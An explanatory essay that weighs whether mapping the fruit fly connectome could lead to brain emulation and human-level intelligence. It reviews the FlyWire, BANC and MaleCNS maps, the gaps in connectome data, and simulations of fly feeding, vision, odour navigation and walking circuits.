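# Can Brain Emulation or Connectome Mapping Lead to Human-Level Intelligence? The Evidence from the Fruit Fly

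## What is a connectome, and why might a fly's lead to human-level intelligence?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the most complex animal whose central nervous system neuroscientists have mapped in full, synapse by synapse. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, yet a fly can walk, fly, court a mate, navigate long distances and form lasting memories. Some people see the fly's map as the first step towards emulating a human brain. They reason that a computer model would behave as a brain does if it copied the brain closely enough. A copy of a human brain would then have human-level intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform the range of cognitive tasks that people can.

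The reasoning is older than the fly maps. Its classic statement is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a "roadmap" that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At that time, the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm.

### Neurons, synapses and a table of numbers

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. In the standard picture, it adds up the signals it receives from other neurons and fires when the total crosses a threshold, sending a brief pulse, or spike, along its branches. Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the most common kind, the sending neuron releases a substance called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition).

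Two connected fly neurons usually share several synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first map of a whole adult fly brain. It defines a connection from neuron A to neuron B as all the synapses from A to B. Most connections in the map have fewer than ten synapses, but the strongest has more than 2,400.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an essay on simulated flies, describes the connectome as a matrix, a table whose entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. In a signed matrix, inhibitory connections get a minus sign. For example, an invented three-neuron circuit might consist of a taste cell S that responds to sugar, an inhibitory neuron N, and a motor neuron M that extends the fly's mouthparts. S makes 10 synapses onto N and 20 onto M, and N makes 15 onto M.

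| | from S | from N | from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| to S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to N | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| to M | 20 | −15 | 0 |

To work out what the circuit does, we need both the table and a rule for how neurons respond. Suppose that time runs in steps, that each synapse passes on one unit when its sender fires, and that a neuron fires if it has just received at least 8 units. When sugar touches the taste cell, S starts firing and continues while the sugar stays. One step later, N has received 10 units and M has received 20, so both fire. A step after that, M receives only 20 − 15 = 5 units, so it stops firing for as long as the sugar stays. The mouthparts therefore respond when sugar arrives but not while it remains. Three neurons and a simple rule are enough to produce a small piece of behaviour, which is the basic reason for hoping that wiring explains a lot.

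Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped 139,255 neurons in the fly's brain, so the full matrix has that many rows and columns, or about 19 billion entries. Nearly all are zero. They counted 2.7 million connections of five or more synapses, about one for every 7,200 possible pairs. At that cut-off, the median neuron within the brain has 11 input partners and 13 output partners.

Researchers infer the plus and minus signs. Software uses the electron microscope images to predict which neurotransmitter each synapse releases, and the researchers assume that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. They also assume that each neuron releases only one of these substances, although some fly neurons are known to release more than one. According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, several checks suggest the neurotransmitter predictions are highly accurate overall, but the prediction for any single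 synapse could be wrong. If the prediction for a whole neuron is wrong, every entry in that neuron's column of the matrix may have the wrong sign.

### How researchers make a map

The first connectome, of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans*, took about a decade to map. According to *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), skilled researchers traced the worm's neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images. An adult fly has several hundred times as many neurons, too many to trace by pen.

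To map a connectome, researchers stain a dissected brain with heavy metals so that the cell membranes stand out in an electron microscope. Light microscopes are too coarse, since the finest branches of a neuron are under 200 nanometres across and the gap at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres. For one of the fly maps, a team cut the brain into 7,010 sections, each about 45 nanometres thick, and collected them on a tape that ran through the microscope. Another team instead used a beam of ions to repeatedly shave the surface off a block of tissue, and imaged each fresh face.

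Software aligns the images into a single volume, and neural networks follow each cell's outline from one image to the next. Other networks mark the synapses. The tracing software sometimes fuses branches that belong to different neurons or cuts a branch off from its own neuron. A single false merger can give one neuron all the partners of another, so people have to check and correct the result. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that this proofreading took 33 person-years for their map of the female brain. The proofreaders were staff at Princeton and Cambridge, fly researchers from dozens of laboratories, and volunteers, including top players of an online neuron-tracing game. When proofreaders went over 826 neurons again, little changed, and the existing reconstructions scored 99.2 per cent against the new ones by volume.

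The thin end branches, or twigs, are mapped less completely because proofreaders concentrate on the thick backbone of each neuron. Most of the receiving sides of synapses sit on these twigs. In that same brain, the software found about 130 million synapses. About 94 per cent of the sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 45 per cent of the receiving sites do, and the finished map has 54.5 million synapses with a known neuron at both ends. The losses are spread across many small fragments, so a connection made of many synapses will nearly always show up, though with some synapses missing. The team reports that it catches almost every connection of more than nine synapses. Weak connections can be missed entirely, however, and every count in the matrix is likely to be too low.

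### Three maps of the adult fly

Three maps matter most to whether a fly can be copied. FlyWire, named after the online community that built it, is the 2024 map of a female's brain. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) comes from another female, and *Nature* published it in June 2026 as *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. MaleCNS maps the central nervous system of a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and *Cell* published the final version in September 2026.

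| | FlyWire | BANC | MaleCNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | female | female | male |
| Covers | brain | brain and nerve cord | brain and nerve cord |
| Published | October 2024 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Neurons | 139,255 | about 160,000 | about 166,700 |
| Proofreading | 33 person-years | 38.6 person-years | 44 person-years |
| Detected synapses with both partners identified | about 42% | 18% | 40% |

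Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls MaleCNS the largest brain map to date and counts 125 million synaptic connections in it. The imaging alone took seven ion-beam microscopes 13 months. The percentages in the last row are not strictly comparable because each project trained its own synapse detector, but BANC is clearly the least finished of the three at the level of single synapses. Unlike FlyWire, it also lacks the lamina, the first processing layer behind the compound eye.

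Each map shows one individual. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the FlyWire brain with an earlier map of part of another female's brain, and found that cell types and strong connections were largely the same in both. Connections that had more than ten synapses, or that supplied over 1 per cent of a cell's input, nearly always recurred. The exact number of synapses in a connection varied much more, even between the left and right halves of the same brain. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. These differences may not matter much for a model of a typical fly, but they might matter a great deal for a copy of a particular fly, including what it has learned.

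BANC and MaleCNS include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. The motor neurons for a fly's eyes, antennae and mouthparts are in its brain, but those for its legs and wings are in the cord. On the FlyWire map, a pathway from the eye to a leg therefore stops at the neck, where about 1,300 descending neurons leave the brain. Researchers tried to bridge the gap by matching the cut fibres to those in other flies' nerve cords, but could match only a minority. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on BANC, compares the older maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. With the cord included, a modeller can connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and let it move the legs, which is why Mineault thinks the cord is a potential "game changer".

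The cord also matters because, if the BANC team's estimates are right, a copy of the brain alone would lack much of the machinery that produces a fly's actions. The team used the wiring to estimate how much each neuron influences every other, and found that the neurons that drive a body part mostly get their strongest influence from sensory neurons in that same part. The motor neurons of the pharynx, for instance, depend most on sensors in the pharynx. The regions for learning and navigation seem to supervise these local loops from a distance. These estimates are based on anatomy, and the team says they are no substitute for experiments.

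### What the maps leave out

The invented circuit can behave differently even when its synapse counts stay the same. If each of N's synapses were only half as strong as each of S's, M would receive 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 units, stay above its threshold, and keep firing while the sugar lasts.

The synaptic weight, which is how strongly one neuron affects another, has changed. A connectome gives the number of synapses, which only approximates the weight. The approximation is reasonable because more synapses generally mean a stronger effect, and the first simulations on these maps used weights proportional to the number of synapses. But Dorkenwald and colleagues point to fly neurons in which an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. They also note that inhibition sometimes works by shunting current away, so it does not simply subtract from the excitation as N does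 in the example.

The fly connectome is missing almost all electrical synapses, or gap junctions, which are channels that let current flow directly from one neuron into the next. The fly images are not sharp enough to show them reliably. The worm's connectome does include them. In the fly, they probably matter at least for the internal clock. *Synaptic connectome of the Drosophila circadian clock* mentions early evidence that clock neurons are rich in gap-junction genes, and these junctions can affect the daily rhythm of activity and rest.

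The maps also lack properties of the neurons themselves. The images show a neuron's shape but not its threshold, how fast it loses charge, which ion channels it has or how long its signals take to arrive. If M's threshold in the example were 25 instead of 8, sugar would never move the mouthparts. In some large fly neurons, parts of the same cell work more or less independently, so the cell might be better modelled as several units. The maps help with this because they record where on the cell each synapse sits.

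Neurons also release peptides and other substances that drift through the tissue and change how whole groups of cells respond, including cells with which they share no synapse. To map this second network of chemical modulation, researchers would need information that electron microscope images don't contain. *Endocrine cybernetics*, a review of how such peptides steer an animal's decisions, explains that they would have to find which neurons carry the matching receptors, and then measure how far each substance spreads before dilution, physical barriers and enzymes stop it.

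Finally, a connectome records a brain's wiring at a single moment. The FlyWire map shows the brain of a seven-day-old female as it was when she died. It may hold traces of what she had learned, but it does not contain the plasticity rules, which determine how a synapse or a neuron changes with experience. It therefore does not directly show what she would have learned later.

Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that connectomes are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system, which seems right. How much the missing information matters is harder to say and will differ from circuit to circuit. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist at the University of Arizona, told The Transmitter that researchers have documented mismatches between anatomical and functional connections in both flies and worms. Other kinds of data can fill some of the gaps. Gene expression gives clues to a neuron's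 channels and receptors, and recordings of living brains show what the neurons do. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists recording brain activity as one of three capabilities that emulation requires, along with mapping and modelling. No one has yet recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single neurons, and the closest attempt covers about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish.

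### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary use a brain simulation is any computer model of a brain's activity, however loosely it matches the animal. An emulation has to meet a stricter standard. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing its internal operations, and they put the difference in a short formula. Let a system have a state x, which changes from one moment to the next depending on its input I, and which produces an output O:

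x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its rule for moving from state to state is also the same as f, apart from how the states are labelled. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match the original spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done.

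A one-line program that extends the mouthparts for one step whenever sugar appears would simulate the sugar circuit well, but it contains nothing that corresponds to the inhibitory neuron N. If an experimenter silenced N in the fly, the mouthparts would stay out, and the program could not predict this. An emulation would predict it, and should also correctly predict what happens in other situations that its builders never tested. Human-level intelligence depends heavily on coping with new situations, so a model fitted only to known behaviour is not enough.

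Whole-brain emulation means a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics, and so its behaviour, at a stated level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum criteria require the model to cover at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, rest on an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale of individual spikes. Each neuron may be modelled as a single point with no shape.

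Researchers disagree about whether that is enough detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most of the experts chose levels four to six, which range from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. They thought that images with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough, and the FlyWire images are slightly finer, at 4 by 4 by 40. But even level four requires each neuron's firing properties and the changing state of each synapse, which a connectome omits.

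### Three routes to a machine that thinks

Copying a brain is one of several ways people hope to reach human-level AI. It appeals to them because it seems to require little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a team could emulate a brain if it knew all the parts and the local rules by which each part changes, without understanding how the parts produce intelligence. They acknowledge that in practice the team would need some understanding to decide which data are relevant and to test the result. In 2008 they also saw an advantage over ordinary AI research because emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far away success was.

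The same maps can also be used for reverse engineering, which means working out what a brain's parts compute and why, then rebuilding the computation in another form. Kyllmann and Keesey compare the brain to a microprocessor, which no engineer could figure out without a wiring diagram, though they admit the analogy is imperfect. Reverse engineering would produce an idea, such as a new kind of memory or a better way to learn from a few examples, and the machine that used it need not resemble a fly. MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that produced the first worm connectome and co-led the work on MaleCNS, has something similar in mind in its announcement *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, which predicts that connectomics will likely spur "brain-inspired" AI.

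In the algorithm-first approach, researchers design a learning method, apply it to more data with more computing power, and keep what works. This approach, which produced today's large language models, does not require a brain map. The models' artificial neural networks draw partly on early ideas about neurons but do not copy any animal's wiring.

### The argument in four premises

The step from a fly's connectome to human-level intelligence is easier to judge once it is broken into separate claims. As an argument for copying, it needs all of these:

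1. Wiring fixes behaviour. Given the connectome, and perhaps some modest additions, a model will do what the animal does.
2. The method scales to humans. What works for 140,000 neurons can also work for 86 billion.
3. The copy can learn. It changes with experience as the original would, and does not merely respond.
4. This arrives before the other routes. Otherwise human-level AI will already exist by the time someone emulates a human brain.

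Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap relies on a weaker assumption than the claim that wiring fixes behaviour. They assume only that below some level of detail, the brain's finer workings stop mattering, which they call scale separation. They give the example of a laser, whose beam physicists can predict without following every atom. Turbulence lacks this separation because small-scale motion keeps affecting the large-scale flow. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulence at every scale. Someone who expects the connectome alone to be enough is assuming that the cut-off lies at the level of neurons and synapse counts, or very near it.

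Scaling up from a fly's brain to a human's would take more money and machines, since a human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons, but it also poses a scientific problem. Much of a fly's wiring is the same from one fly to the next, so researchers can check one map against another and combine data from many flies. The parts of a human brain that hold a person's knowledge presumably differ a lot between people, so researchers may not be able to do the same for those parts.

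Learning is easy to overlook because a model can look impressive without it. In a frozen-weight model the connections never change, so it can respond to sugar but cannot learn that a certain smell predicts sugar. On the roadmap's scale of success, a "functional brain emulation" only has to produce activity typical of a brain, such as a waking or sleeping state. A "species-generic emulation", one level up, must show the full range of behaviour and the full capacity to learn. Only this higher level amounts to human-level intelligence, and reaching it requires plasticity rules, which the maps do not contain.

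Unlike the others, the claim about timing could fail even if emulation works perfectly. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the risk that other technologies, such as artificial intelligence, will overtake brain emulation. A late emulation might still be very valuable to medicine and neuroscience, but it would not be how human-level AI came about.

The case for copying rests on these four claims, but reverse engineering requires much less. A single good idea from the fly's mushroom body could improve a learning algorithm even if nobody ever maps a human brain and the fly's connectome leaves most of the fly's behaviour unexplained. But reverse engineering requires someone to understand what the circuit is doing, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

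## How much of the fly's behaviour follows from its wiring?

The case for copying a brain begins with the premise that wiring determines behaviour. The fly is a good test of this because researchers have its wiring diagram and know from experiments on living flies what many single cell types do. They usually build a model from the connectome, add as little else as possible, and compare the result with the animal. On the evidence so far, wiring explains a lot about short pathways from a sense to a muscle, but much less about circuits that feed back on themselves or adjust activity already under way.

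### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

In theory, the premise looks doubtful. Suppose two neurons, A and B, inhibit each other through 10 synapses in each direction, and both receive a steady 12 units of excitation from elsewhere. Under the sugar circuit's rules, a neuron fires if it has just received at least 8 units. If A fires first, B receives 12 − 10 = 2 units and stays silent, so A keeps receiving the full 12 and keeps firing. If B had fired first, B would have kept firing instead, so the pair's activity preserves a record of which neuron fired first.

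Now suppose neurons tire and have to rest for two steps after firing three times in a row. A fires three times and stops, which frees B from inhibition. B then fires three times and stops, which frees A, and the two take turns as long as the drive lasts. If neurons don't tire but need only 2 units to fire, both fire all the time.

| Properties of the neurons | What the pair does |
|---|---|
| Fire at 8 units, never tire | Holds a memory of which fired first |
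| Fire at 8 units, rest after three spikes | Alternates |
| Fire at 2 units, never tire | Both fire constantly |

The synapse counts are the same in every row. A modeller who had only the connectome could not tell which behaviour to expect.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks: a teacher that represents the brain, and a student that has the same connectome but lacks the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. The researchers trained the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons. Their full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine neural activity.

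However, the wiring becomes much more informative when combined with recordings from a few neurons. In tests that included the circuit behind a fly larva's movements and the adult fly's internal compass, these recordings let the student infer the activity of the remaining neurons much better than chance. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. When the student lacked the connectome, the inference failed.

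Work on crabs shows the reverse problem, in which different circuits produce the same behaviour. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, the neurobiologist Eve Marder (2018) summarises experiments on a small cluster of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Many properties that matter to the rhythm vary two- to sixfold between animals, yet all the animals produce healthy rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes similar variation in simulated circuits. In a set of model circuits that all fired in the same order, seven of the 15 adjustable parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the values allowed.

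If healthy animals get by with different values, a model may not need the exact ones to behave normally. But normal behaviour is then weak evidence that the model's internal values are correct. The crabs in Marder's experiments coped well with large changes in temperature and acidity, and the differences between them appeared only when conditions became so extreme that their circuits "crashed". A model fly might pass every ordinary test and still break down in conditions that a real fly would survive. According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, the crab rhythm also tolerates changes in synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels, which a connectome leaves out.

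### A brain of identical neurons

These arguments show that wiring could fail to determine behaviour, but how often it does so in the fly has to be tested. The simplest test is to simulate the brain while ignoring the missing properties, an approach Mineault classes among "YOLO sims". In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) did this by giving the same properties to all 127,400 neurons in an early version of the FlyWire map.

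Each neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. Two quantities describe it at any moment: its voltage v, and the input g that is still acting on it. They change as follows:

τ<sub>m</sub> dv/dt = (v<sub>rest</sub> − v) + g

τ<sub>s</sub> dg/dt = −g

The resting voltage v<sub>rest</sub> is −52 millivolts. The time constants τ<sub>m</sub> and τ<sub>s</sub>, 20 and 5 milliseconds, set how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest and how quickly an input fades. When v passes −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to −52 and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches its partners 1.8 milliseconds later and changes g in each of them by

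Δg = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses in the connection and s is +1 if the sender excites and −1 if it inhibits.

Suppose that a neuron is at rest when a spike arrives through 20 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps from 0 to 20 × 0.275 = 5.5 millivolts. If the simulation moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage rises in the next step by (0.1 / 20) × 5.5, or about 0.03 millivolts, to −51.97. Meanwhile g shrinks by (0.1 / 5) × 5.5 = 0.11, to 5.39. Over many such steps, the voltage peaks less than 1 millivolt above rest, about 9 milliseconds after the spike arrives, and then falls back. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire. Most connections are far weaker, so a neuron usually fires because several partners are active at nearly the same time or one of them is firing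 fast.

Shiu and colleagues took all but one of the constants from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. They chose the remaining one, 0.275, so that sugar-sensing cells firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the fly's mouthparts, to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in. Its other responses are predictions, and the team tested many of them in living flies by using light to switch specific neurons on or off.

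In the largest test, researchers activated 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region one at a time, in the model and in flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its mouthparts, and 10 did. Of the 95 predicted to have no effect, four made the fly lift its mouthparts. In a separate test, the researchers silenced six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for extending the mouthparts to water, and five were.

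More surprisingly, the model predicted that a group of taste cells previously linked to an attraction to salt would suppress feeding on weak sugar but would not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and flies behaved that way. The model was also tested on the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, where two groups of touch-sensitive cells connect directly to the same neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. It predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the neuron, and recordings confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone would probably suggest that both groups would activate it. In the model, the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress that neuron, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

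Experiments confirmed 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could test. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the large activation test lifted the mouthparts, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent on that test. Without that test, the team puts the accuracy at 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted number. Accuracy across all the predictions stayed at 85 to 88 per cent when the team raised or lowered that number by 30 per cent.

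The model's errors tend to occur where behaviour seems to depend on something the model leaves out. A neuron called Phantom inhibits its partners, yet activating it makes a real fly extend its mouthparts. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding pathway to fire. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so there is no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another neuron, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. Flies fed as poorly when the team disrupted Usnea's ability to make neuropeptides as when they silenced it, so Usnea probably acts through a chemical signal that the connectome does not show.

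Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons. The predictions therefore test a few narrow pathways well but leave nearly all of the brain untested. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation like this as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

### Using a task to fill in the missing properties

A modeller who knows what a circuit is for can use that knowledge in place of measurements. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* for the optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns. They took the wiring from connectome data but did not specify how fast each cell type responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of one synapse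 between each pair of connected types. This left 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

The researchers then trained the model, adjusting the 734 numbers until its output matched the motion in short video sequences. They did not train it on recordings from flies, so they could test its neurons against recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and focused on the ten that detected motion best.

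Most fly visual neurons respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. Experiments had shown which for 32 cell types, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, neurons called T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the cells that send them input would not respond to direction.

To find out how much of this came from the wiring, Lappalainen and colleagues ran models with the same connectome but random values for the unknown numbers. These models still predicted well whether neurons prefer brightening or darkening, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. In this circuit, wiring and signs are enough to predict a simple preference. Detecting direction requires comparing signals that arrive at slightly different times, which also depends on the properties of the neurons and synapses.

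Training did not remove all the ambiguity. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in flies. The 50 trained models all had the same wiring and training task, but in some this subtype responded to upward motion, in some to downward motion, and in some to neither. The upward group had the smallest average error, but only slightly (5.297, compared with 5.316 for the downward group). In the downward models, two of the cell types that feed T4 had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening, so one mistake compensated for another. This is the same ambiguity as in the two-neuron puzzle, but in a circuit of 45,669 neurons. As Beiran and Litwin-Kumar would expect, recording from the T4 subtype in a living fly is enough to rule out the wrong models and determine the preferences of the other two cell types.

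Part of the success may come from the fact that fly neurons connect to few of their possible partners. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They hid the connection strengths, rebuilt each network from its wiring and its task, and compared its neurons' activity with that in the original. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 per cent of possible connections were present, but 0.38 when 80 per cent were. When they also supplied rough connection strengths, the median stayed above 0.9 at every density. Synapse counts give some information about strength, so a real connectome lies between having the wiring alone and having rough strengths as well.

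The method's main limit is that researchers have to know what task a region performs. Vision researchers had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but it is much harder to define a training task for a region whose purpose is unclear. Even in the visual system, pairs of cell types with similar connections often respond differently, as Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford found when they recorded from many of them. Clandinin said in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that connectome-based simulations may offer a "sketch" of what a region does without being reliable about each cell.

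### An untrained nervous system in a simulated body

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) returns to the untrained approach and extends it to the nerve cord. It applies the equations and constants of Shiu and colleagues, unchanged, to the BANC map. The resulting network treats 172,433 cells as neurons, including about 6,400 that the map labels as glia or other non-neurons.

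Before connecting it to a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, and wrote down the pass mark for each in advance. They also ran every test on a rewired control, in which each neuron keeps its sign and its number of connections but has different partners. To pass, a pathway had to work in the real wiring, fail in the control and have the expected effect.

Seven of the 15 passed. Sugar drove the mouthparts and bitter suppressed them. Two sets of visual neurons that detect approaching objects drove the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an escape jump. Two steering pathways and one for grooming with the front legs also passed. In most cases, pathways that supplied at least about 2 per cent of their target's incoming synapses could activate it when driven hard enough, while those that supplied 0.03 per cent or less could not. If the same rule held in real flies,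 researchers could use it to judge where anatomy is a good guide to function, but the exact cut-off depends on the model's synaptic strength and threshold.

Those constants may not transfer well from one map to another. In the BANC model, sugar cells firing 100 times a second produced no response in MN9, although Shiu and colleagues had chosen the value 0.275 to give a strong response at that rate. When the sugar cells fired 200 times a second, MN9 fired only about twice a second. The most likely reason is that BANC is less complete. For example, the average neuron of the most common mushroom-body type has about 37 outgoing synaptic links in BANC, compared with about 200 in an earlier map.

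Several of the failures have a clear biological cause. In one, the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron for the jump did not. Only 13 chemical synapses connect the two, counting both sides of the body. In a real fly, gap junctions also join them, but the map lacks these. The pathway worked once Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side, equal to 104 chemical synapses.

The model also got steering wrong. When a neuron called DNa02 fires on one side of a walking fly, the legs on that side take shorter strides and the fly turns that way. In the model, DNa02 made the leg motor neurons on its own side more active, which turned the simulated body away from that side. The model's nerve cord is silent until it receives input, so a steering neuron has no leg activity to reduce. With background input from the odour receptors, DNa02 turned the body the correct way when activated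 on the right, and a related neuron, DNa01, did so when activated on either side.

This makes the score of seven look generous. The pass mark for DNa02 and the other steering pathway was set in advance and required only more leg activity on the stimulated side, which turns the simulated body in the wrong direction. Adding background activity doesn't solve everything either, because the response to sugar fell below its pass mark when every neuron received random input about twice a second.

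The model's response to odours was less like a real fly's. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's most common cell type, and different odours activate different sets. In the model, an odour activated 68 per cent of Kenyon cells. The most active cells for two unrelated odours overlapped by 90 per cent, and about two thirds of all Kenyon cells kept firing after the odour was gone. These differences also undermined an experiment in which the team tried to train the model to avoid one odour.

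Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to a loop between two groups of neurons in the antennal lobe, where smell signals first enter the brain. Some of the local neurons there are excitatory, and the model treats each of their many chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. In the fly, these neurons act largely through electrical synapses, and inhibition dominates. When the team cut the strength of these neurons' synapses to 15 per cent of its original value in the model, the number of Kenyon cells that responded fell within the fly's range. They chose 15 per cent to match other researchers' recordings of how many Kenyon cells respond in living flies, not because of anything in the connectome.

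Too many Kenyon cells were active, partly because the software wrongly predicts that APL, an inhibitory neuron that keeps the fly's odour response sparse, is excitatory. Correcting this lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68 to 42 per cent, which is still several times too high.

The model still guided simulated flies to odours. Minnick and colleagues released 20 of these flies, each with different random inputs, in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources.

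| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired control | 18% |
| Real wiring, mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed without senses | 2% |

For the replay, the team recorded the leg commands from a successful run and played them back to a fly that started facing 30 degrees away from the original direction. A fly with working senses reached 94 per cent of the sources from the same rotated start. The model was therefore correcting its course and did not depend on a lucky sequence of steps.

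The gap between 95 and 18 per cent does not prove that the wiring contains the fly's ability to navigate, because two hand-written rules connect the network to the body. One of them compares the odour on the left and right and works out which way to turn. The network supplies the valence, a number that represents the balance between mushroom-body neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. The valence determines whether and how strongly the fly turns towards the smell. It averaged 1.41 in the real wiring and 0.11 in the rewired control.

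When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and fixed the valence at 1.44, the fly again reached every source in a test arena, in all 20 runs. A constant could therefore replace more than 4,600 neurons without making the fly any worse at reaching the sources. The mushroom body's output hardly varied in the intact fly either, at about 154 spikes per step in every run. In this test, the real wiring contributed a strong, steady signal to approach, which the shuffled wiring failed to pass on. That is a real effect of the wiring, but it is far short of working out a route. Minnick and colleagues say that the rescue experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

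### Walking, and what rewiring can show

Another way to handle unknown neuron properties is to draw them at random many times. If nearly every draw gives the same behaviour, the exact values probably don't matter much. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the nerve cord. It modelled 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs and drew four properties at random for each. Bingni Brunton, one of the senior researchers, told The Transmitter that she had first called the project "a terrible idea" (*Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*).

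The researchers were looking for a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. They applied a steady stimulus to each of 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain, and only 37 scored above 0.5 on a scale of how rhythmically the leg motor neurons fired in response. One of the highest-scoring was DNg100, which other researchers already knew could make even a headless fly walk. Stimulating it produced rhythms consistently across 1,024 random draws, and in a female's nerve cord as well as a male's.

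Pugliese and colleagues then removed neurons one by one for as long as the rhythm continued. In 62 per cent of attempts on the male map, they ended with the same three neurons. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second, which excites the third, an inhibitory neuron that silences the other two. With its input gone, the inhibitory neuron falls silent and the cycle starts again. On the female map, they found the same two excitatory neurons but a different inhibitory one.

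The model also correctly predicted that another type of descending neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements in flies when the team activated it with light. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 sped up both the model's rhythm and the stepping of headless flies. The model's rhythm persisted despite random errors of up to about 10 per cent in the synapse counts, which is roughly the uncertainty in the maps. However, the model did not coordinate the left and right legs, so it reproduces only part of walking.

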